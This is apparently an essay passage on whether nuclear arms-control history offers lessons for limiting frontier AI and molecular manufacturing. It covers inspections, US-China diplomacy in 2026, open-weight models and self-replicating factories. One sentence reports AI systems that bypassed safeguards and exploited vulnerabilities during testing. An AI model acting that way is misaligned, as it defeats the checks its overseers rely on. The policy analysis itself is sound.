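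Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspectors. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count.

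Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. A proposed freeze failed, but SALT I succeeded once unilateral monitoring had improved. The INF Treaty required inspections, but negotiators agreed to them only once the security risk seemed mild.

These cases fit the theory, but they do not show that inspections mattered more than politics. The INF talks also succeeded after Gorbachev came to power, and a leader who wants better relations may find foreign inspectors less threatening. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) accepts that inspections are a real problem but first asks why adversaries negotiate at all.

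The danger of letting inspectors into AI facilities depends on what else they would find there. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites in a country with a free press than at military sites in a secretive one. Commercial data centres are therefore safer to inspect than missile bases, though China's government would probably have more to hide than America's. But an inspector with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the whole model, a risk that doesn't arise when inspectors count missiles. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre to prevent this.

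### Telling permitted AI from forbidden AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet governments have still limited ships, aircraft, rockets and reactors. They argue that two other features matter more to whether states can agree: how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. If the two versions look alike, inspectors must look more closely, and if the technology is everywhere, a close look exposes more secrets. Agreement is least likely when both problems occur.

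A treaty covering every use of AI would be hard to verify because inspectors would need access to many workplaces and would have to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones. The largest training runs are easier to deal with because only a few companies can afford them. A treaty covering only those runs would open far fewer workplaces to inspection, but inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one.

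In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) study past attempts to restrict weapons and conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably not feasible, but that limits on particular uses might be. In their account, states want to limit a weapon when its horror or destabilising effects seem to outweigh its usefulness. Whether the limit works depends on how clear it is, whether states can check that others comply, and how many states must take part.

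A rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons does well on most of these tests. States would give up little of military value by accepting it, the danger is obvious, and only nine states need to follow it. Compliance would be very hard to verify, though. A limit on the most capable AI models does worse, because such models could be enormously valuable and there is no agreed measure of which ones are dangerous.

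### The superpowers then and the AI powers now

By the time they negotiated SALT, leaders in Washington and Moscow agreed that a nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries, but Trump and Xi have no such agreement about AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says the technology must develop under human control. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Xi's position does not prove that he is more worried than Trump, since rules that slowed the leading country would help China catch up.

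The superpowers were also more evenly matched when they first agreed on limits. In 1962 the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers and could agree to a freeze without accepting inferiority. The gap between the United States and China in AI depends on what one measures. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Each government is likely to prefer the limit that favours it. A limit on computing power could lock in America's advantage in chips, while a limit on what models can do would let China draw level.

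Unequal states can still make agreements. In the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a limit on its large warships of three-fifths the tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

The small number of governments involved is more encouraging. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly all the world's nuclear warheads. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China could have a similar motive, since they control most of the computing power needed for advanced AI. They would still need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

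Missile launchers were simple for the United States and the Soviet Union to count, but the SALT I freeze on them let both sides keep adding warheads. A limit on training computation alone could similarly let states keep improving their AI in other ways.

Cheating would have gained either side fairly little in 1972, because each had thousands of warheads and a few dozen hidden missiles would not have let it escape retaliation. Coe and Vaynman note that for the same reason, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A secret AI project would gain a state little more than those hidden missiles would have if AI progress comes in small steps, as Mazarr expects, but far more if a few months' lead could be decisive, as Hendrycks and Khoja think.

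Governments that expected to lose control of superintelligence would have a reason to sign a treaty and much less reason to cheat by building it secretly. Shared belief in that danger is therefore probably the most important condition for a treaty, and it is the one that the United States and China are furthest from meeting.

The superpowers owned the weapons they agreed to limit, while private companies own most of the leading AI models. The US government has shown that it can control these companies. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's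 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Access to AI models before release would come too late to enforce a treaty on dangerous training. Still, the US government's reluctance to use its power over companies seems a bigger obstacle than the limits of that power. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that several Western leaders think Washington is reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology that is driving American growth and share prices.

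### Whether agreement needs a disaster

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known case of a near disaster that led to cooperation. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they did not limit their missile launchers until May 1972, nine and a half years after the crisis, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986.

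The Cuban missile crisis made the US and Soviet governments more eager to avoid an accidental war, but not to reduce their weapons. Soviet leaders had backed down while behind in long-range missiles, and they spent the next decade catching up. If an AI crisis had similar effects, governments might quickly agree on warnings and a few narrow bans, then compete even harder for years before accepting real limits.

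Rival states sometimes agree to limit weapons without a crisis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there. But neither superpower badly wanted such weapons, whereas both the United States and China want advanced AI.

The kind of disaster would matter too. If a company lost control of a model and barely managed to stop it, both governments might conclude that the same could happen to them. But a loss of control serious enough to convince everyone might be irreversible. A devastating cyberattack might instead make the victim want stronger AI for its own defence. Bessent already argues that America's technological lead is its best protection against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

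Some people hope that warnings will be enough to make states limit AI. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology companies' own warnings require urgent international legal action. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions AI systems that have already bypassed safeguards during testing and exploited vulnerabilities. These incidents helped persuade a group of governments to act, but not the United States.

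### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments discussed the subject repeatedly in the autumn of 2026 but did not agree on any limit to how capable AI may become.

| Date | Initiative | Supporters | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body |
| 25–26 September | AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Talks about risks and benefits, and warnings about incidents |
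| 9 November | Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Shared testing methods, ways to shut models down, and incident reports |
| 19 November | Understanding on military AI | United States and China | Human involvement in major military decisions |
| 23 November | Appeal for a global framework | UN Secretary-General | Risk management with independent oversight, within a year |

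The September call is the closest of these to a proposal for nuclear-style control. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would make testing compulsory. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the United States abstained and that the call resembles a proposal by Anthropic. Few leading developers are in the countries that backed it. But the Netherlands, which published the call, is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips, so the group could have some leverage if its members were willing to use it.

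Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. An earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments and ten companies and was still open to new supporters.

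In one useful promise, developers commit to having ways to shut down the models they run, even during training and internal use, which rules about releases would miss. But they promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The later text adds verification to its list of urgent needs without explaining how it would work. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power. That may also be why it was easy to sign, since the signatories accepted few limits that a rival would need to check.

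The US-Chinese talks matter more for any future limits. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing models before release. The two governments made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

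The incident channel resembles the communications link of 1963, but this time the two governments agreed to it without a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A government might also hesitate to report an accident if doing so would reveal how advanced its models were, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

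At their November meeting in Shenzhen, where they also discussed nuclear weapons with Putin, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. Someone who has only a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation might not be in control of the decision, even though a human would technically be involved.

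The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two governments are evidently willing to discuss accidents while competing as hard as before. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this would require common ways to evaluate and verify the risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A year may be enough to agree on principles and testing standards, but it would be very fast for a system of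 inspections. Almost four years passed between Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech and the creation of the IAEA.

### Open-weight models

An agreement among a few states would also have to deal with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The best ones, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed models. Suppose the United States and China agree to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, and a closed American model gains it in January. If open-weight models are six months behind and companies keep publishing them, anyone could have the same ability by July.

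The United States and China could extend the agreement to cover the publication of model weights. China could prevent much of it on its own, because so many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. But free models help those companies win users abroad, so China would probably want something in return, such as better access to chips. Other countries would object too. Participants at the Barbados summit wanted shared pools of computing power for poorer countries, and a rule against open weights could leave those countries more dependent on American and Chinese companies. Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement would need to offer them something in exchange.

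A halt to development would face a related problem, because developers outside the agreement who had enough chips could catch up with the leading companies within months and then pull ahead. They might slow down without the leaders' work to learn from, but a government that had agreed to stop could not rely on that.

Published models also affect the incentive to cheat. A secret project could start with a strong open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises the project's chance of success, so an agreement needs more inspection. A small secret lead may be worth less if everyone has good models, but that would do little to reassure a government that expected the lead to grow quickly.

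The Paris Call sets no limit on what developers may publish. Its signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open weights. The promise to shut models down applies only to operations within a developer's control, which does not include copies that other people have downloaded.

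## Whether the nuclear lesson applies to nanotechnology

The fourth premise of the optimists' argument covers nanotechnology as well as AI. Most of the nanotechnology that companies now sell consists of coatings, materials and medical products that owe their properties to structures a few billionths of a metre across, and it poses no danger comparable to nuclear war. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes how researchers fold strands of DNA into shapes that might deliver drugs or form parts of sensors, although possible immune reactions and the difficulty of making them in bulk still limit their use. The main worry about today's products is that tiny particles may harm people or wildlife. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* identifies this as the one issue on which a broad consensus was forming. Regulators can treat this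 risk much as they treat other chemical hazards, and they have little to learn from nuclear history in doing so.

The "nanobots" on Pinker's list of fashionable fears belong to molecular manufacturing, which nobody has yet achieved. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea as "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), but later renamed it because the word had come to cover so much other research.

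### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually mix substances and rely on their molecules colliding at random. Drexler proposed machines that would instead hold reactive molecules and position them so that each new bond formed where the designer wanted it. In *Engines of Creation*, he called these machines assemblers and imagined them building almost anything, including more assemblers.

His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes something closer to an ordinary factory, small enough to stand on a desk. Conveyors carry molecules to tiny positioning devices, which join them into small parts under computer control. Larger devices join those parts into bigger ones until they have made a product large enough to pick up, which could be another factory.

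Such a factory would be fast because its small parts move only short distances. Drexler calculates that a machine with parts a million times smaller can repeat its motions a million times as often, and so make a million times as much per kilogram of machinery. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, cites Drexler's estimate that such a system could make its own weight in products in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes.

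### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. He argued in 2001 that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the four letters in which the two men argued about this.

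Drexler replied that he had never proposed gripping individual atoms. His machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley then asked whether the factory would contain enzymes. If it did, he argued, it would need water, and enzymes working in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern industry.

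Drexler answered that there would be no enzymes, because holding the molecules in the right position would do much of what enzymes do and prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

Drexler made the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Experiments would have to settle the length of the list, and few had been done by 2003. The New Atlantis concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That is a weak reason for confidence, because a design can withstand criticism and still fail when built. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus about whether the technology was feasible or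 when it might arrive.

### Laboratory work by 2026

Researchers have recently begun to add to Smalley's list. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, describes a way to use specially made molecules as tools in a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms. The team includes Robert Freitas, who wrote the 2000 study of runaway replicators.

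Two papers from 2026 describe experiments with the method. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and building carbon chains one step at a time. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reports adding carbon to a silicon crystal and removing silicon atoms from it. These experiments are good evidence that mechanical positioning can control some reactions without enzymes. But they involve very few kinds of reaction, and a factory would need many, repeated with hardly any errors.

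Speed is a bigger obstacle. An AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory took more than 25 hours to build a structure by moving single molecules (Adrien, 2026, *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*). Freitas estimates that the simplest self-copying machine would contain about 70 million atoms. A microscope that placed one atom a minute without error would need 133 years to build it. An arm working at the speed Drexler proposes, a million operations a second, would take 70 seconds.

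Industry is mostly pursuing other goals. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) describes a company that makes microscopic machines directly from code, but the machines' parts are far larger than molecules. *中国原子级制造* (孙, 2026) reports that the physicist Song Fengqi of Nanjing University expects that atomic-scale manufacturing may enter a new phase of industrial growth within ten years. Song's examples are better chips and optical devices rather than factories that copy themselves.

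*Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal. Past forecasts are a reason for caution. Nobody is close to molecular manufacturing in 2026, although in 2003 Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, had "very little doubt" that it would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years (The Kurzweil Library, *Molecular Manufacturing*, 2003).

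### Runaway replication

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. Freitas used physics to work out how fast such machines could do this. The simplest machine able to live off plants and animals might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed its descendants, they could consume all life on Earth in a little over two hours.

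Self-replicating machines drifting on the wind from one place would take about a month to cover the planet, although an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could reduce that to six hours. A shortage of materials might also slow them. Some published designs contain so much sulphur that gathering it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

Heat is the strictest limit on how fast these machines could work. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of them would release about 100 megajoules. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. If they completed their last doubling in 12 days, the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water. Freitas therefore expects satellites to detect the heat in time for people to respond.

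Freitas's figures are less reassuring for airborne replicators. He thinks it would be very difficult, but possible in theory, to build replicators almost entirely from elements in the atmosphere and power them with sunlight. In his calculation, they could block out the sun within about two days. Present instruments could detect a 1 per cent dimming, but complete darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might give an earlier warning. As a defence, Freitas proposes dropping a fleet of nanorobots from a million sites to sweep the air with a fine net. Governments would need to have that fleet ready beforehand, which would require technology about as advanced as the replicators themselves.

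The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger more seriously. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that something like grey goo has already happened twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. He thinks the only defence against an easily made version might be to stop anyone from developing it. His examples show that self-copying things can transform a planet, but both changes took far longer than the days Drexler feared.

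An accident of this kind looks unlikely. Freitas thinks such a machine would take a long, deliberate effort to design. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argue that nobody needs one for useful work. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explains that non-replicating manufacturing systems are simpler and more efficient. A factory that receives purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside does not need equipment to find raw materials, break them down or move around, and it stops if its owner cuts off the supply.

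This removes most of the reason to fear an accident and makes a ban easier to accept, but it does not stop someone from building a free-living replicator on purpose. Freitas proposes an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves. Governments would give up little by agreeing to it, as with the longest-lived nuclear treaties.

### An arms race between factories

A nanofactory that cannot escape can still make weapons, and it may also make more factories. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes one intended to be able to duplicate itself. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from strategic competition involving such technology.

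Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argues in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that nuclear weapons created a stalemate, while molecular manufacturing would reward whoever moved first. If factories can double in number every fifteen minutes, a country that starts fifteen minutes after its rival will have half as many. A country would therefore have strong reasons to start as soon as it suspected that its rival had. A full military build-up might take as little as a day.

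Gubrud thinks the resulting forces would also be dangerous in a crisis. Huge numbers of small weapons would mingle at sea and in orbit, where a surprise attack could destroy many of them almost at once. Swarms of sensors could find the submarines that now guarantee retaliation. Machines could dig shelters for whole populations within days, which would make nuclear threats less frightening. Gubrud concludes that "deterrence will become obsolete".

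That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Gubrud expects nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until molecular machines are highly refined, and doubts that any country will gain a decisive lead. A government that felt vulnerable could also build more warheads or hide them better. The fifteen-minute figure comes from theoretical designs, and Gubrud expects early factories to be slower. His argument about starting first does not depend on the exact time, but slower copying would leave more time for diplomacy.

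### How doubling changes a weapons limit

Suppose a treaty allows two rival countries 1,000 conventional missiles each, and each missile weighs 8 tonnes. Both countries destroy the rest of their missiles while inspectors watch. But one country has hidden a one-kilogram factory that can make its own weight in products every day. That country first uses the factory to make more factories.

- After 10 days the factories weigh about 1 tonne.
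- After 13 days they weigh about 8 tonnes, as much as one missile.
- After 23 days they weigh 2²³ kilograms, or about 8,389 tonnes.
- On day 24 they make 8,389 tonnes of missiles instead of more factories, which is enough for 1,048.

The country has more than doubled its permitted force in 24 days. An ordinary plant that made 100 missiles a year would take ten years to make 1,000. The table repeats the calculation for other copying times and estimates the power the factories would need while making the missiles, using Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram.

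| Time for a factory to make its own weight | Time to produce 1,000 missiles | Power needed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 24 weeks | 1.3 gigawatts |
| 1 day | 24 days | 9 gigawatts |
| 6 hours | 6 days | 37 gigawatts |
| 15 minutes | 6 hours | 890 gigawatts |

Inspectors who counted the country's existing missiles would learn very little about how many it could have next month. Destroying factories would not help much unless inspectors found all of them. If they destroyed 99.9 per cent of the factories, the remaining ones would replace the losses in about ten doublings, which is ten days in the main example. A country that lost 99.9 per cent of its nuclear warheads would need years to rebuild.

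The calculation assumes that the owner has enough raw material, that the factories rarely break down, and that they can make every part of a missile. It also leaves out nuclear warheads. Molecular manufacturing would rearrange atoms but could not turn one element into another, so a country would still need uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Nuclear inspectors would therefore still have these materials to count, even if molecular machines made uranium easier to mine and enrich.

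### What inspectors could look for

IAEA inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) considers it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium oxide powder, since a crude bomb would otherwise be fairly simple. Molecular manufacturing might not depend on any material that is so hard to obtain. Open Philanthropy describes it as using materials abundant on Earth, and carbon is available almost everywhere. Advanced AI, by contrast, depends on chips that only a few companies can make.

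Electricity and heat are the most promising substitutes. In the daily-doubling example, the factories would end up needing about as much power as nine large power stations produce, and satellites could probably detect the heat. But most of that demand comes in the last few days. On day 13, 11 days before the missiles were ready, the factories would need about 9 megawatts, roughly what a small data centre uses. Drexler thinks very efficient designs might need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of Freitas's figure. At that level, even the final day would take about 9 megawatts.

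Early factories would be easier to control than later ones. Gubrud expects them to need special chemicals, more energy and perhaps vats of fluid, while later ones might draw their materials directly from their surroundings. Governments could track the special chemicals and inspect the sites that used them. Inspections would be most likely to work early on, when governments might not yet believe they were necessary.

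### Proposals for control

Drexler's early strategy was for responsible developers to reach nanotechnology first and keep a safe lead while they built defences. In his debate with Smalley, he said it was imperative for the United States and its allies to pursue vigorous research, and compared failure to develop molecular manufacturing to "unilateral disarmament". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow the people working on defences.

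The nuclear precedent for this strategy is discouraging. The American monopoly lasted four years and did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept international control. Gubrud thinks a leader in molecular manufacturing would also have a lead of a few years at most, and would have to decide whether to use it to stop any rival from catching up. Other governments would know this and speed up their own programs. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of Drexler's later book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a similar scenario in which a Japanese project becomes partly secret, European researchers do the same, and a year later the US Department of Defense funds an American project.

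Under preventive arms control, governments would assess the military uses of a technology and limit the most dangerous ones before anyone deployed them. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the physicist Jürgen Altmann assesses uses that he thought possible within 10 to 20 years, including tiny sensors, autonomous vehicles and implants in soldiers' bodies. He considers whether each would undermine existing arms control and the law of war, or set off a new arms race. Most of these uses do not depend on molecular manufacturing, so states could start without settling the argument between Drexler and Smalley.

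The Outer Space Treaty's early ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a good precedent for this approach. Sean Howard drew on the same idea in 2002 when he called for an "inner space treaty". His article *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, from the Pari Center, urges the existing arms control and nonproliferation system to take up nanotechnology. Deciding what to ban is harder than it was for bombs in orbit, which are easy to define, because a factory that makes medical equipment could switch to making weapons within a day.

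The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, drafted voluntary guidelines for developers. The central rule is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can follow it by making machines depend on an artificial fuel or on instructions from outside. The guidelines are sensible protection against accidents, but a government could obey this rule and still build a secret arsenal.

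Gubrud's proposal deals with arsenals directly. He argues that governments could do much to verify a ban on using assemblers to make weapons if they wanted control, although such a ban is easily dismissed as unverifiable. They could at least check that nobody was producing weapons in enormous quantities. Each country would let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory. Gubrud admits that a serious crisis might cause members to withdraw. With factories like those in the example, a country that expelled the monitors could have a new arsenal within weeks. By contrast, when New START inspections stopped, the United States and Russia still had limited numbers of warheads. Because of the risk of withdrawal, Gubrud ultimately wants a single international security system, which would require governments to give up at least as much sovereignty as they refused to surrender in 1946.

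### Which parts of the nuclear record apply

The reduction in warheads is the least useful part of the nuclear record for nanotechnology. Washington and Moscow could build far too many warheads and correct the mistake decades later because each one took scarce material and a large industry to replace. Scrapping the products of a self-copying factory would achieve much less if the factory survived, because it could easily make more.

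The nuclear rules on production are more relevant. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have put the dangerous plants under international ownership, but the IAEA later inspected them instead. A molecular factory would be much harder to keep track of, because one small copy could be used to rebuild the rest. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer parallel, since living organisms also multiply from a small sample and civilian laboratories use much of the same equipment. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on a ban without inspections.

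No country has a molecular factory or any weapons made by one, so inspectors would have nothing to inspect and a treaty could not yet set a meaningful limit on numbers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* suggests that it may be too early for work on the problem to make much difference, and that drawing attention to the technology could speed it up. It also predicts warning signs, such as companies forming around the research. CBN Nano Technologies could count as such a sign, although it publishes its results and its experiments are still a very long way from a factory. Governments could follow such work at little cost and agree to ban foraging replicators while nobody has a programme to protect.
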